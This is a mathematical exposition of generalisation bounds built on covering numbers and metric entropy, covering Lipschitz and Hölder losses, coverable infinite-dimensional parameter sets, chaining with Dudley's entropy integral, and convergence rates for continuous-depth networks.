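- Step 3 needs a bounded or *sub-Gaussian* loss. Sub-Gaussian means that E exp(λ(X − E X)) ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for some s and every λ, as for a normal variable with standard deviation s. The term for the centres becomes s √(2 log(2N)/n), and a loss in [0,b] is the case s = b/2. Ratti needs this generality because the noise in inverse problems is usually Gaussian and so has no upper limit. Step 4 uses the boundedness of the loss and does not carry over. Ratti bounds the expected value and suggests Markov's inequality, which at δ = 0.05 multiplies the bound by 20. If L is uniform, the union bound over the centres avoids this factor.

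- The Lipschitz constant enters in steps 1 and 2. Ratti allows a random factor with mean m̄ in place of a uniform L, and the expected cost of rounding is then 2m̄ε. Suppose that 99% of the inputs in the running example have values up to 1 and the rest up to 100. The uniform constant is 100, but m̄ is at most 1.99. Step 3 still has to allow for the rare large losses.

- Steps 2 and 3 need a finite covering number at the chosen radius, in the metric of the Lipschitz condition. For example, the model that predicts θ(x), the value of θ at a point x, is 1-Lipschitz in the sup norm. Adding a narrow spike of height 1 to θ hardly moves it in the L1 norm but changes one prediction by 1, so an L1 cover is no use for this model. A sup-norm cover does work for a model that is Lipschitz in the L1 norm, because it is also an L1 cover.

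- Step 3 also needs Θ to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the centres depend on the examples, and Hoeffding's inequality fails for them as it does for the trained parameter.

### Reading off a norm after training

The designer often does not know how large or steep the trained parameter will be. One remedy is to fix a sequence of sets Θ₁, Θ₂, … in advance and apply the bound to each of them. In the running example, let Θⱼ contain the functions with slope at most j and values in [−1,1], and give Θⱼ the failure probability δ/(j(j+1)). These probabilities add to δ, because 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + … = 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at once. After training, the designer measures the slope of θ†, rounds it up to the next whole number j, and uses the bound for Θⱼ.

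Choosing the limit after training adds log(j(j+1)) to log N. Suppose the trained function has slope 2.3, with n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The bound for j = 3 is 0.303. If the designer had chosen the limit 3 beforehand, it would be 0.300, and with a limit of exactly 2.3 it would be 0.290. Most of the small increase from 0.290 to 0.303 comes from rounding the slope up to 3, and a finer sequence of limits would reduce it.

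*Structural risk minimisation* builds the same idea into training by choosing the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with j. In the classical theorem that Latorre quotes for classifiers, the classes have VC dimensions V₁, V₂, …, and the sum of exp(−Vⱼ) must be finite so that the failure probabilities again have a finite sum. This method requires a sequence fixed beforehand, so it doesn't cover sets built around the trained parameter, such as a small ball centred on it or the path that training took. Leroux and colleagues survey the separate theory that such sets require.

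### Weaker conditions

The proof also works if the loss is only *Hölder continuous* in θ, meaning that moving the parameter by r changes the loss by at most Lr^α for some 0 < α ≤ 1. The rounding error becomes 2Lε^α and the rest of the proof stays the same, but the balls must be smaller to keep the same error. With L = 1, a rounding error of 0.1 needs ε = 0.05 if α = 1 and ε = 0.0025 if α = 1/2. If log N(ε) grows like ε^(−p), the metric entropy of the models grows like ε^(−p/α), so halving α doubles the exponent.

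Hölder continuity arises naturally when the prediction solves a minimisation problem. Ratti considers reconstructions that minimise a misfit to the measurements plus a learned convex penalty g_θ(x) plus η‖x‖². Because of the last term, the total cost at distance s from the minimiser exceeds its minimum by at least ηs². If the penalties for θ and θ′ differ by at most τ at the two minimisers, comparing the costs there gives s² ≤ τ/η, where s is now the distance between the minimisers. So if the penalty is Lipschitz in θ, this argument gives only Hölder continuity with exponent α = 1/2 for the reconstruction.

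For a general *modulus of continuity* ω, an increasing continuous function with ω(0) = 0 that limits the change at distance r to ω(r), the rounding term is 2ω(ε). *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) states the transfer lemma in this form. Covering Θ at the largest radius r with ω(r) ≤ ε is enough to cover the models at radius ε. The paper studies learners that receive examples one at a time from an adversary, with no probability distribution, so it does not use steps 3 and 4. It instead bounds the total loss by an integral of the metric entropy over all radii.

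In their setting, the modulus can even allow a coarser cover of the parameters. They measure the distance between two models by the loss of one model's prediction against the other's, which for the squared loss gives ω(r) = (Lr)². With L = 1, a radius of 0.01 for the models needs only a radius of 0.1 for the parameters. This works because they assume that some model in the class predicts every target exactly. With a noisy target, the squared error changes in proportion to the change in the prediction, so this advantage disappears.

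The Lipschitz condition also only needs to hold locally. Step 2 compares θ only with a centre within ε, so if ε ≤ r₀, it is enough for the condition to hold for parameters within r₀ of each other. For a loss in [0,b], this local condition implies a global one with constant max(L, b/r₀), because the losses of two parameters at least r₀ apart differ by at most b, which is at most b/r₀ times their distance. This constant can be very large if r₀ is small, which matters for chaining, where the proof also compares distant parameters.

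The loss may have heavier tails than a sub-Gaussian variable. The square of a normal variable is only *sub-exponential*, meaning that the probability of a value beyond t falls like exp(−t/k) for some scale k instead of exp(−t²/k²). Squared errors with Gaussian noise have such tails. In Ratti's bound for this case, the term for the centres is of order k log N / √n, with log N in place of √(log N).

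That bound can be improved. For a sub-exponential loss, the inequality for E exp(λX) in step 3 holds, up to constants, for every λ up to order n/k, but Ratti's proof uses only values up to order √n/k. Using the full range gives a term of order k √(log N / n) whenever log N is at most n, the same order as for a sub-Gaussian loss. With log N = 50 and n = 10,000, this reduces the term from 0.5k to 0.07k, before constants.

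## Which infinite-dimensional parameter sets have finite covering numbers?

The single-scale bound requires a finite cover of Θ. In finite dimensions every bounded set has one, but in infinitely many dimensions a bounded set may not. We therefore have to restrict Θ further, for example by limiting how steep its functions are. Whether a given restriction is enough also depends on the metric.

### Bounded sets without a finite cover

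A *Hilbert space* is a vector space with an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, in which every Cauchy sequence converges. The functions on [0,1] with a finite L2 norm form one. This space contains infinitely many vectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1 that are all at right angles to each other, such as √2 sin(πt), √2 sin(2πt), √2 sin(3πt) and so on. They all lie in the unit ball, and by Pythagoras any two of them are √2 apart. Two points in the same ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart. So if ε is below √2/2, about 0.71, each ball contains at most one of these vectors, and no finite number of balls covers the unit ball.

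By the earlier volume argument, the covering number is infinite for every radius below 1. At radius 1, a single ball covers the whole set, so the covering number is 1.

The same thing happens in the running example if θ can be any function with values in [−1,1]. Let r_k be the function that alternates between +1 and −1 on 2^k equal pieces of [0,1]. Any two of these functions differ by 2 on exactly half of the interval, so their L1 distance is 1. The set therefore has no finite cover at any radius below 1/2 in L1, or in the L2 or sup norm, where the distances are larger. FAU's *Generalization bounds for neural ODEs*, a guide from a German university research group, notes the same obstacle for continuous-depth networks whose weight functions are only assumed to be bounded.

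### What makes a set coverable

An infinite-dimensional set has a finite cover at radius ε if all but finitely many of its directions are too short to matter at that radius. The simplest case is a box containing all sequences (θ₁, θ₂, …) with |θₙ| ≤ 1/n, where the distance between two sequences is their largest coordinate difference. At ε = 0.1, every coordinate from the tenth onwards lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the single value 0 covers it. The first four coordinates need 10, 5, 4 and 3 values, and the fifth to the ninth need 2 each, so the smallest cover has 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 19,200 balls. Allard and Bölcskei (2025), in *Metric Entropy of Ellipsoids in Banach Spaces*, construct optimal covers of such boxes, which give, to their knowledge, the first exact formula for the metric entropy of an infinite-dimensional body.

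In a Hilbert space the corresponding set is an ellipsoid. Its points are the sums θ₁e₁ + θ₂e₂ + … for which the squares of θₙ/λₙ add up to at most 1, where λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the semi-axes. The ellipsoid is totally bounded exactly when λₙ tends to zero. If it does, dropping all coordinates after the q-th moves a point by at most λ_(q+1). We can choose q so that this is at most ε/2. The remaining q-dimensional ellipsoid has a finite cover of radius ε/2, so the full ellipsoid has a finite cover of radius ε. If instead every λₙ is at least some λ > 0, the ellipsoid contains a full ball of radius λ, which has no finite cover at any radius below λ.

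Such ellipsoids arise when Θ is a ball in one norm and we measure distances in a weaker one. If every ball of the stronger norm is totally bounded in the weaker norm, the space with the stronger norm is *compactly embedded* in the space with the weaker one. The standard example is a *Sobolev ball*, the set of functions whose derivatives up to order k have L2 norms that together stay below a fixed bound. For periodic functions, differentiating sin(2πjt) k times multiplies its amplitude by (2πj)^k. Bounding the k-th derivative therefore bounds the coefficient at frequency j by a constant multiple of j^(−k), which tends to zero as j grows.

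By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a set of continuous functions on [0,1] is totally bounded in the sup norm if and only if it is bounded and *equicontinuous*. Equicontinuous means that for every η > 0 there is an h > 0 such that no function in the set changes by more than η between points at most h apart.

To prove that the condition is enough, take the step h for η = ε/4 and place grid points h apart. Round the value of each function at each grid point to the nearest multiple of ε/2, and group together the functions with the same rounded values. There are finitely many groups. Two functions in the same group differ by at most ε/2 at each grid point, and so by at most ε/2 + 2η = ε everywhere. One function from each group then gives an ε-cover.

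Conversely, suppose that a finite ε-cover exists. Its centres are continuous functions on [0,1], and there are finitely many of them, so there is a δ > 0 such that no centre changes by more than ε between points at most δ apart. Every function in the set is within ε of some centre, so it changes by at most 3ε between such points.

Functions with ‖θ′‖₂ ≤ 1 are equicontinuous, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |θ(s) − θ(t)| ≤ √|s − t|. Bounding the functions' values and the L2 norm of their first derivatives is therefore enough to guarantee a finite cover in the sup norm.

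### A cover for functions with limited slope

Let Θ be the set of K-Lipschitz functions on [0,1] with values in [−R,R]. Rounding the value at every grid point separately gives a larger cover than necessary, because each value nearly determines the next. Marion gives a full proof that a smaller cover exists, and credits the result to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959).

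1. Place grid points in time at spacing ε/(2K), and choose starting values at spacing ε/2 between −R and R.

2. The centres are all the zigzag paths that begin at one of the starting values and have slope +K or −K between neighbouring grid points. On each piece the path rises or falls by exactly ε/2.

3. For a given θ, choose a starting value within ε/2 of θ(0). At each later grid point, go up or down, whichever ends closer to θ.

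4. The path then stays within ε/2 of θ at every grid point. Suppose that this holds at one grid point, where the path has the value g. By the next grid point θ changes by at most ε/2, so its new value lies between g − ε and g + ε. The path can move to g − ε/2 or g + ε/2, and every number in that range is within ε/2 of one of the two.

5. Every other time is within ε/(4K) of a grid point. Over that distance θ and the path each change by at most ε/4, so they are never more than ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = ε apart.

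There are at most 4R/ε starting values and two choices for each piece. Marion bounds the number of paths by (4R/ε) · 2^(2K/ε + 2), which gives

log N(ε) ≤ log(16R/ε) + (K/ε) log 4.

For K = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are 40 starting values and 20 pieces, which gives 40 × 2²⁰ paths, or about 42 million. The formula rounds this up to 168 million, whose logarithm is about 19, the value used in earlier sections.

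Some of these paths leave the range [−R,R], so they are not in Θ, but the proof of the single-scale bound requires a bounded loss at the centres. Cutting the paths off at R and −R fixes this without making any path steeper or moving it farther from any θ in Θ.

No other cover can be much smaller. Suppose K ≤ R, split [0,1] into m equal pieces, and consider the 2^m zigzag paths that start at 0 and go up or down by K/m on each piece. Any two of them are 2K/m apart at the end of the first piece where they differ, so if ε < K/m, no ball of radius ε in the sup norm contains both. At ε = 0.01 and K = R = 1, taking m = 99 gives log N ≥ 68.6, while the cover above gives log N ≤ 146.

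With m functions θ₁, …, θₘ, Marion measures distance by the largest value over t of |θ₁(t) − θ′₁(t)| + … + |θₘ(t) − θ′ₘ(t)|. Covering each function at radius ε/m keeps the sum below ε, and combining the m covers gives

log N(ε) ≤ m log(16mR/ε) + m²K log 4 / ε.

One factor of m comes from the number of functions and the other from the smaller radius. With m = 10, K = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1,460. If we instead measured distance by the largest difference in any single function, the radius could stay at ε and the bound would be 189. But the model's Lipschitz constant in that distance can be up to m times larger, which would again require a smaller radius.

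### The metric is part of the condition

If one distance never exceeds another, every cover in the larger distance is also a cover in the smaller one, so a weaker metric makes Θ easier to cover. But the model must then satisfy a stronger condition, because parameters that are close in the weaker metric must give nearly the same loss even if they are far apart in the stronger one.

The step functions that jump from −1 to 1 at an arbitrary time in [0,1] have no finite sup-norm cover at any radius below 1. At radius ε = 0.1, the family needs 10 balls in the L1 norm and 200 in the L2 norm, where functions with jumps at s and s′ are 2√|s − s′| apart. The L1 and L2 covers work for the running example but not for the model that predicts the value θ(x).

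FAU works in the sup norm and deals with the problem by fixing the jump times. The weights in its network are constant on r equal pieces of time and may change only between pieces. With input dimension q, width w and a limit R on the size of the weights, the bound is

log N(ε) ≤ w(2q + 1) r log(2wR/ε).

Here w(2q + 1) is the number of weights on one piece, so this is a parameter count that grows in proportion to r.

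For networks of this kind, the jump times do not have to be fixed. Marion's proof that the network's output is Lipschitz in its weights first uses the integral over time of the difference between two weight functions, then replaces this integral by the largest difference. Without this last step, the proof shows that the output is also Lipschitz in the L1 norm over time. In this norm, functions with r pieces and free jump times have finite covers. If all the weights jump together, describing the free jump times takes only r − 1 extra numbers.

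In the L1 norm, a restriction on shape, such as monotonicity, can replace a limit on slope. Let Θ be the set of all nondecreasing functions from [0,1] to [−1,1], which may have any number of jumps. Split [0,1] into m equal intervals, and on each interval replace θ by its value at the left end, rounded down to the nearest −1 + 2k/m with k an integer. The error at any point of an interval is at most the increase of θ over that interval plus 2/m. The increases add up to at most 2, so the L1 error is at most (2 + 2)/m = 4/m. Each rounded function is given by a nondecreasing sequence of m values, each chosen from m + 1 possible values. There are fewer than 4^m such sequences, so log N(4/m) ≤ m log 4. At ε = 0.1, m is 40 and this bound is 55. With 10,000 examples, the single-scale bound on the expected largest gap in the running example is then 0.31.

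Similarly, bounded convex functions on [0,1] have finite covering numbers in the L1 and L2 norms but not, at small radii, in the sup norm. Guntuboyina and Sen (2012), in *Covering Numbers for Convex Functions*, show the sup norm failure with the functions max(0, 1 − 2^j t) for j = 1, 2, 3, .... These are convex with values in [0,1], and any two are at least 1/2 apart in the sup norm. The L1 and L2 norms avoid this problem because a convex function with values in [−1,1] has slope at most 2/δ at any point farther than δ from both ends of the interval. It can be very steep only near the ends, where the strips are too narrow to add much to an integral. Guntuboyina and Sen cover the functions strip by strip, using narrower strips towards the ends and replacing the function by 0 on the last one. Their result is useful because statisticians who fit a convex curve to data usually know no limit on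 its slope.

Restrictions on the inputs can also make Θ coverable. Suppose again that θ can be any function with values in [−1,1], but that every input curve x in the running example is 1-Lipschitz, like a temperature that cannot change too quickly. Let Φ(t) be the integral of θ from 0 to t. Integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ θ(t) x(t) dt = Φ(1) x(1) − ∫₀¹ Φ(t) x′(t) dt.

Since |x| ≤ 1 and |x′| ≤ 1, the predictions of two parameters differ by at most twice the sup distance between their integrals Φ. Each Φ is 1-Lipschitz and starts at 0, so the 2⁴⁰ zigzag paths from 0 with 40 pieces cover these integrals at radius 0.05. Each path is the integral of a function with values ±1, which belongs to Θ. This gives a cover of radius 0.1 for the predictions with log N ≤ 28, and for 10,000 examples the bound on the expected largest gap is 0.28. The alternating functions r_k are no longer an obstacle, because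 the integral of r_k never exceeds 2^(−k), so for large k they give nearly the same predictions on slowly changing inputs. The guarantee holds only if future inputs also change slowly.

### How fast the entropy grows

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Kolmogorov defined metric entropy in 1956 to study whether functions of three or more variables are compositions of functions of fewer variables. One version of this question can be settled using covering numbers. A fixed formula that combines functions of two variables with slopes at most K depends on those functions in a Lipschitz way. By the transfer lemma, the entropy of the functions it produces therefore grows no faster than that of its components, which grows like ε^(−2). The entropy of the 1-Lipschitz functions of three variables grows like ε^(−3), so the formula cannot produce all of them, whatever K is. By the time Lorentz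 reviewed the subject in *Metric entropy and approximation* (1966), there were separate papers on the entropy of analytic functions, functions of bounded variation and several other classes.

The *entropy exponent* is the power p in log N(ε) ≈ ε^(−p). It is 1 for the Lipschitz functions on [0,1], and d/α for functions on the cube [0,1]^d with α bounded derivatives. If the cube is split into small cubes of side h, a Taylor polynomial on each one approximates the function with an error of order h^α. An error of ε therefore needs h of order ε^(1/α), which gives a number of cubes of order ε^(−d/α). Once the polynomial on one cube is known to accuracy ε, only a limited number of choices remain for the next, like the two slopes of the zigzag paths, so log N(ε) is at most proportional to the number of cubes. Placing a bump of height proportional to h^α, up or down, on each cube shows that the exponent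 cannot be smaller.

Up to constants, ε = 0.01 requires 100 cubes for functions of one variable with one derivative, and 10 with two derivatives. Functions of ten variables require 10²⁰ cubes with one derivative and 100 with ten.

For ellipsoids the exponent follows from the semi-axes. Keep only the first q coordinates and compare the volume of the ellipsoid with that of a ball of radius ε. This gives

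log N(ε) ≥ log(λ₁/ε) + … + log(λ_q/ε).

If λₙ = c n^(−a), the best q is the one at which λ_q = ε, so q = (c/ε)^(1/a) and the sum is about aq. Allard and Bölcskei (2024), in *Entropy of Compact Operators with Applications to Landau-Pollak-Slepian Theory and Sobolev Spaces*, prove that this is the correct leading term, so log N(ε) ≈ a (c/ε)^(1/a) for small ε. The best earlier general result determined the radius only up to a factor of 6.

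For a Sobolev ball of order k in d variables, the number of frequencies up to size J grows like J^d, so the n-th semi-axis is of order n^(−k/d) and p = d/k in the L2 norm. *Metric Entropy and Minimax Risk of Ellipsoids* (2025) relates the entropy of such ellipsoids to the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve on them.

A *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* is a Hilbert space of functions in which the value θ(x) is the inner product of θ with a fixed function k(·,x), where k is the *kernel*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

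|θ(x) − θ(x′)| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖k(·,x) − k(·,x′)‖.

If the kernel is continuous and the inputs come from a compact set, every ball in this space is bounded and equicontinuous, so it has finite covers in the sup norm. *A close look at the entropy numbers of the unit ball* (2023) studies these covers for kernels on spheres.

In the L2 norm the ball is an ellipsoid whose semi-axes are the square roots of the kernel's eigenvalues. For very smooth kernels, such as the Gaussian, the semi-axes shrink roughly exponentially. If the semi-axes are λₙ = exp(−n), the volume calculation gives log N(ε) ≈ (log(1/ε))²/2. At ε = 0.001 this is 24, compared with 1,000 for semi-axes 1/n. In d variables the power of the logarithm is d + 1, but the entropy still grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so p = 0. *Entropy numbers of Reproducing Hilbert Space of zonal positive definite kernels* (2024) proves upper and lower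 bounds for the Gaussian kernel on the sphere.

| Parameter set | Metric | Exponent p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions from [0,1] to [−1,1] | L1, L2 or sup | no finite cover | functions r_k above |
| Bounded K-Lipschitz functions on [0,1] | sup | 1 | Marion, after Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov |
| Functions with α bounded derivatives on [0,1]^d | sup | d/α | Taylor argument above |
| Sobolev ball of order k in d variables | L2 | d/k | Allard and Bölcskei |
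| Kernel ball with exponentially shrinking semi-axes | L2 | 0 | volume calculation above |
| Nondecreasing functions from [0,1] to [−1,1] | L1 | at most 1 | counting argument above |
| Bounded convex functions on [0,1]^d | L1 or L2 | d/2 | Guntuboyina and Sen |
| Bounded convex functions with limited slope | sup | d/2 | Bronshtein, quoted by Guntuboyina and Sen |

The convex functions have the same exponent as functions with two bounded derivatives, although a convex function can have corners.

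The exponent p determines how fast the generalisation bound can shrink as n grows, but at a fixed radius ε the constants can matter more. For example, the 1-Lipschitz and the 100-Lipschitz functions from [0,1] to [−1,1] both have p = 1, but at ε = 0.1 the zigzag cover gives log N ≤ 19 for the first set and log N ≤ 1,391 for the second.

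## How fast does the bound shrink as the sample grows?

The rate depends on the entropy exponent p and on how many covers the proof uses. A single cover at the best radius gives a bound of order n^(-1/(2+p)). *Chaining*, which combines covers at many radii, gives n^(-1/2) if p is below 2 and n^(-1/p) if p is above 2. For the Lipschitz functions on [0,1], where p = 1, chaining improves the rate from n^(-1/3) to n^(-1/2).

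### The best radius for a single cover

Suppose that log(2N(ε)) ≤ A ε^(-p) for some constant A. The single-scale bound then becomes

E G ≤ 2Lε + b √(A/(2n)) ε^(-p/2).

The rounding term 2Lε grows with ε, and the term for the centres falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ε^(1+p/2) = (pb/(4L)) √(A/(2n)),

so the best radius is proportional to n^(-1/(2+p)), and both terms shrink at that rate. At this radius the term for the centres is 2/p times the rounding term.

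In the running example with slopes up to K = 1, Marion's covering estimate turns the bound into

E G ≤ 2ε + 2 √( (log(32/ε) + log(4)/ε) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000, the radius ε = n^(-1/2) = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.191. This radius is too small, since 0.171 of the bound comes from the centres. The radius n^(-1/3) = 0.046 has the right order in n and gives 0.178, but the best radius is about 0.025, which gives 0.162. For n = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.055 at radius n^(-1/2) = 0.001, 0.037 at n^(-1/3) = 0.01, and 0.034 at the best radius.

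### Chaining, step by step

The single-scale proof treats the gaps at the N centres as unrelated and bounds each one using the full range b of the loss. But two neighbouring centres have nearly the same loss on every example, so their gaps are nearly equal. Chaining uses this by bounding the differences between the gaps at neighbouring centres.

Write X(θ) = R(θ) − Rₙ(θ), and let ε₀ be a radius at which a single ball, with centre c₀, covers Θ.

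1. For k = 1, 2, …, m, take a cover with radius εₖ = ε₀/2^k and Nₖ centres, all of them in Θ.

2. Link each centre at level k to the nearest centre at level k − 1. Each link at level k has length at most εₖ₋₁, and there are only Nₖ of them, one per centre.

3. For any θ, start at the nearest centre c_m of the finest cover and follow the links down to c₀. Then

   X(θ) = X(c₀) + [X(c₁) − X(c₀)] + … + [X(c_m) − X(c_(m−1))] + [X(θ) − X(c_m)].

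4. The difference X(cₖ) − X(cₖ₋₁) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. The two losses differ by at most Lεₖ₋₁, so each term ranges over an interval of length 2Lεₖ₋₁ instead of b. The earlier bound on the largest of finitely many averages then limits the expected largest difference at level k to Lεₖ₋₁ √(2 log(2Nₖ)/n).

5. The last bracket is at most 2Lε_m. The expected size of X(c₀) is at most b/(2√n), because a variable in [0,b] has a standard deviation of at most b/2.

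Adding these up gives

E G ≤ b/(2√n) + 2Lε_m + (√2 L/√n) × (the sum over k = 1, …, m of εₖ₋₁ √log(2Nₖ)).

A finer cover has many more links, but they are shorter. The bound is useful when the link lengths shrink faster than √log(2Nₖ) grows.

The usual form of the result replaces the sum by an integral. Since εₖ₋₁ is four times the distance from εₖ₊₁ to εₖ, and the covering number only grows as ε shrinks, each term of the sum is at most four times the integral of √log(2N(ε)) over that interval. Therefore

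E G ≤ b/(2√n) + 2Lε_m + (4√2 L/√n) ∫ √log(2N(ε)) dε,

where ε runs from ε_m/2 to ε₀/2. This is *Dudley's entropy integral*. Chen and Shin (2022), in *Random Processes*, describe it as the area under the curve √log N(ε), which can be finite even though the curve goes to infinity at ε = 0.

### Three cases

When log(2N(ε)) ≤ A ε^(-p), the k-th term of the sum is at most 2√A εₖ^(1−p/2). Each finer level multiplies this estimate by 2^(p/2 − 1).

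- If p < 2, this factor is below 1. The terms form a convergent geometric series in which the coarse levels matter most. We can let m go to infinity, so the rounding term disappears and the bound is of order n^(-1/2).

- If p = 2, every level contributes the same amount. Stopping at ε_m ≈ n^(-1/2) takes about ½ log₂ n levels, so the bound is of order log(n)/√n.

- If p > 2, the finest level contributes most, and the integral down to zero is infinite. The bound is of order ε_m + ε_m^(1−p/2)/√n. The two terms balance at ε_m = n^(-1/p), which is then also the rate.

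For Lipschitz losses, Ratti obtains the same rates but omits the logarithm at p = 2. *Combinatorial and Structural Results for gamma-Psi-dimensions* (2018) finds the same three regimes for a different measure of complexity, and the entropy integral again exists only below 2. *The Rate of Convergence of Empirical $(p,q)$-Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2026) has a similar cut-off for distances between probability distributions, with rates of n^(-1/2) up to the threshold and n^(-1/p) above it.

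| p | Example: Lipschitz functions of | One cover | Chaining | To halve the bound with one cover, multiply n by | To halve it with chaining, multiply n by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one variable | n^(-1/3) | n^(-1/2) | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | two variables | n^(-1/4) | log(n) n^(-1/2) | 16 | slightly more than 4 |
| 4 | four variables | n^(-1/6) | n^(-1/4) | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | ten variables | n^(-1/12) | n^(-1/10) | 4,096 | 1,024 |

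If the loss is only Hölder continuous in θ with exponent α, p/α replaces p in all the rates. When p > 2α, chaining gives the rate n^(-α/p). Ratti states the slower rate n^(-α²/p) because the radius he chooses does not balance the two terms in his proof. With the balanced radius, chaining gives a faster rate than a single cover for every α, but the rate Ratti states is slower than the single-cover rate for some parameter sets.

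### What chaining requires of the loss

The single-scale bound allows a Lipschitz factor m(z) with a finite mean, but chaining also requires the increments ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ′, z) to be sub-Gaussian for every pair θ, θ′, with a scale proportional to the distance between θ and θ′. A Lipschitz constant L that holds for every example is enough, because the increment then never exceeds L times the distance.

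Ratti makes this a separate assumption and notes that the conditions for the single-scale bound do not imply it. One example is the loss min(1, m(z)θ) with θ in [0,1], where m(z) exceeds t with probability t^(-3) for every t ≥ 1. The loss lies in [0,1] and m has mean 1.5, so the single-scale bound applies. But the increment in the loss between θ = 0 and θ = r equals 1 with probability r³. Ratti measures the scale of a variable W by the smallest t with E exp(W²/t²) ≤ 2. By this measure, the scale of the increment is at least 0.27 at distance 0.01 and at least 0.22 at distance 0.001. Making a link ten times shorter hardly reduces its contribution, while the number of links keeps growing.

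A standard technique called *symmetrisation* solves the problem in this example. It multiplies the losses by independent random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The *Rademacher complexity* is the expected largest value over Θ of

|σ₁ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + σₙℓ(θ, zₙ)| / n,

and it measures how well the losses can match random signs. Chen and Shin prove that E G is at most twice this number. Now hold the data fixed, so that only the signs are random. The difference along a link of length r is then sub-Gaussian, with a scale of at most r/√n times the root mean square of m(z₁), …, m(zₙ). So chaining works whenever m has a finite second moment. In the example the second moment is 3, and √3 takes the place of L, apart from the factor 2.

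### The running example

The zero function is within 1 of every θ in the running example, so ε₀ = 1 and c₀ = 0. The loss at c₀ is |y|, which lies in [0,1], so X(c₀) contributes at most 0.5/√n. With Marion's covering estimate, the links at the first four levels contribute 3.7/√n, 2.3/√n, 1.4/√n and 0.9/√n, and all the levels together contribute 10.5/√n. The chained bound is therefore

E G ≤ 11/√n.

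| Method | Order in n | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cover, ε = n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/4) | 0.191 | 0.055 |
| One cover, ε = n^(-1/3) | n^(-1/3) | 0.178 | 0.037 |
| One cover, best ε | n^(-1/3) | 0.162 | 0.034 |
| Chaining | n^(-1/2) | 0.110 | 0.011 |

By McDiarmid's inequality, adding 0.024 for 10,000 examples, or 0.0024 for a million, turns each of these into a bound that holds with probability 95%. Below about 750 examples, the best single cover gives a smaller bound than chaining.

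The constants depend heavily on the version of the theorem. Kakade bounds the Rademacher complexity by

4α + 12 ∫ √(log N(ε)/n) dε,

where ε runs upwards from α, and α can be any nonnegative number. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) has the same constants. After doubling for the gap, this version gives about 75/√n in the running example. That is 0.75 for 10,000 examples, more than four times the best single-scale bound, and it becomes the smaller of the two only beyond 100 million examples. Adding up the levels directly avoids most of this loss.

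The chained bound also depends on K, the limit on the slope, and grows like √K when K is large. At K = 100 it is about 81/√n, or 0.81 for 10,000 examples, which is not very informative for a loss with range 2.

### Does infinite dimension cause the slow rate?

For continuous-depth networks with m weight functions of slope at most K, Marion uses a single cover of radius ε = n^(-1/2) and obtains a term of order m√K/n^(1/4). He attributes the slow rate to the infinite dimension of the parameter space, since the term vanishes when K = 0. But the exponent 1/4 depends on his choice of radius, and the best radius would give a rate of n^(-1/3) in the same proof.

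The two propositions behind Marion's theorem are enough to get a rate of n^(-1/2) by chaining. His paper does not do this, but the derivation is short.

1. His first proposition limits the change in the network's output to a constant times ‖θ − θ′‖, with the same constant for every input. His loss is Lipschitz in the output, so the loss is Lipschitz in θ with a uniform constant L, and the condition on the increments holds.

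2. His second proposition is the covering estimate for m functions from the previous section, where R limits the size of θ. Its term in K, m²K log(4)/ε, has exponent p = 1.

3. A ball of radius R around zero covers Θ, so ε needs to go no higher than R. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, and the integral of ε^(-1/2) from 0 to R is 2√R. Therefore

   ∫₀^R √log(2N(ε)) dε ≤ R √(m(1 + log(32m))) + 2m √(KR log 4).

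The integral is finite, so E G is at most a constant times L/√n times the right-hand side, plus b/(2√n). Moving any centres outside Θ into it changes only the constant. The term with K keeps its factor m√K, but now shrinks like n^(-1/2) instead of n^(-1/4). For 10,000 examples, n^(-1/2) is 0.01 and n^(-1/4) is 0.1. Because p is below 2, infinite dimension does not slow the rate here.

The same improvement occurs for other sets with p = 1. For nondecreasing functions, Kakade gets (log(n)/n)^(1/3) from a single cover and (log(n)/n)^(1/2) from chaining. Chen and Shin treat the Lipschitz functions θ on [0,1] as the models, with loss θ(x). Their cover is rougher than Marion's, with log N(ε) of order log(1/ε)/ε, but they still obtain n^(-1/2) because the integral stays finite despite the extra logarithm.

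*Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Verma and Kumar, 2025) also states a rate of n^(-1/2) for continuous-depth networks and compares it with Marion's n^(-1/4). The proof has a gap, because it covers the possible paths of the network's internal state as functions of time, while a generalisation bound needs a cover of the maps from inputs to outputs. Covering the paths is not enough, since two networks can send one input along nearly the same path but produce quite different outputs for another.

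*Numerical and statistical analysis of NeuralODE with Runge-Kutta time integration* (2025) applies Dudley's inequality to networks with finitely many weights. It obtains a bound of 48DW²Λ/√n for depth D and width W, where Λ is a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. The bound again shrinks as n^(-1/2), but it now depends on the size of the network.

### Are these rates optimal?

No method can give a uniform bound that shrinks faster than n^(-1/2) in the running example. Let x(t) be 1 for all t or −1 for all t, each with probability one half, and let y = 1. The loss is then 1 minus the prediction. The largest gap, attained by both θ = 1 and θ = −1, is the absolute value of the average of n random signs. Its expected value is about 0.80/√n. For 10,000 examples this is 0.008, and the chained bound of 0.110 is about 14 times as large. For a million examples, the chained bound is still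 about 14 times the expected gap, while the best single-scale bound is about 42 times the expected gap.

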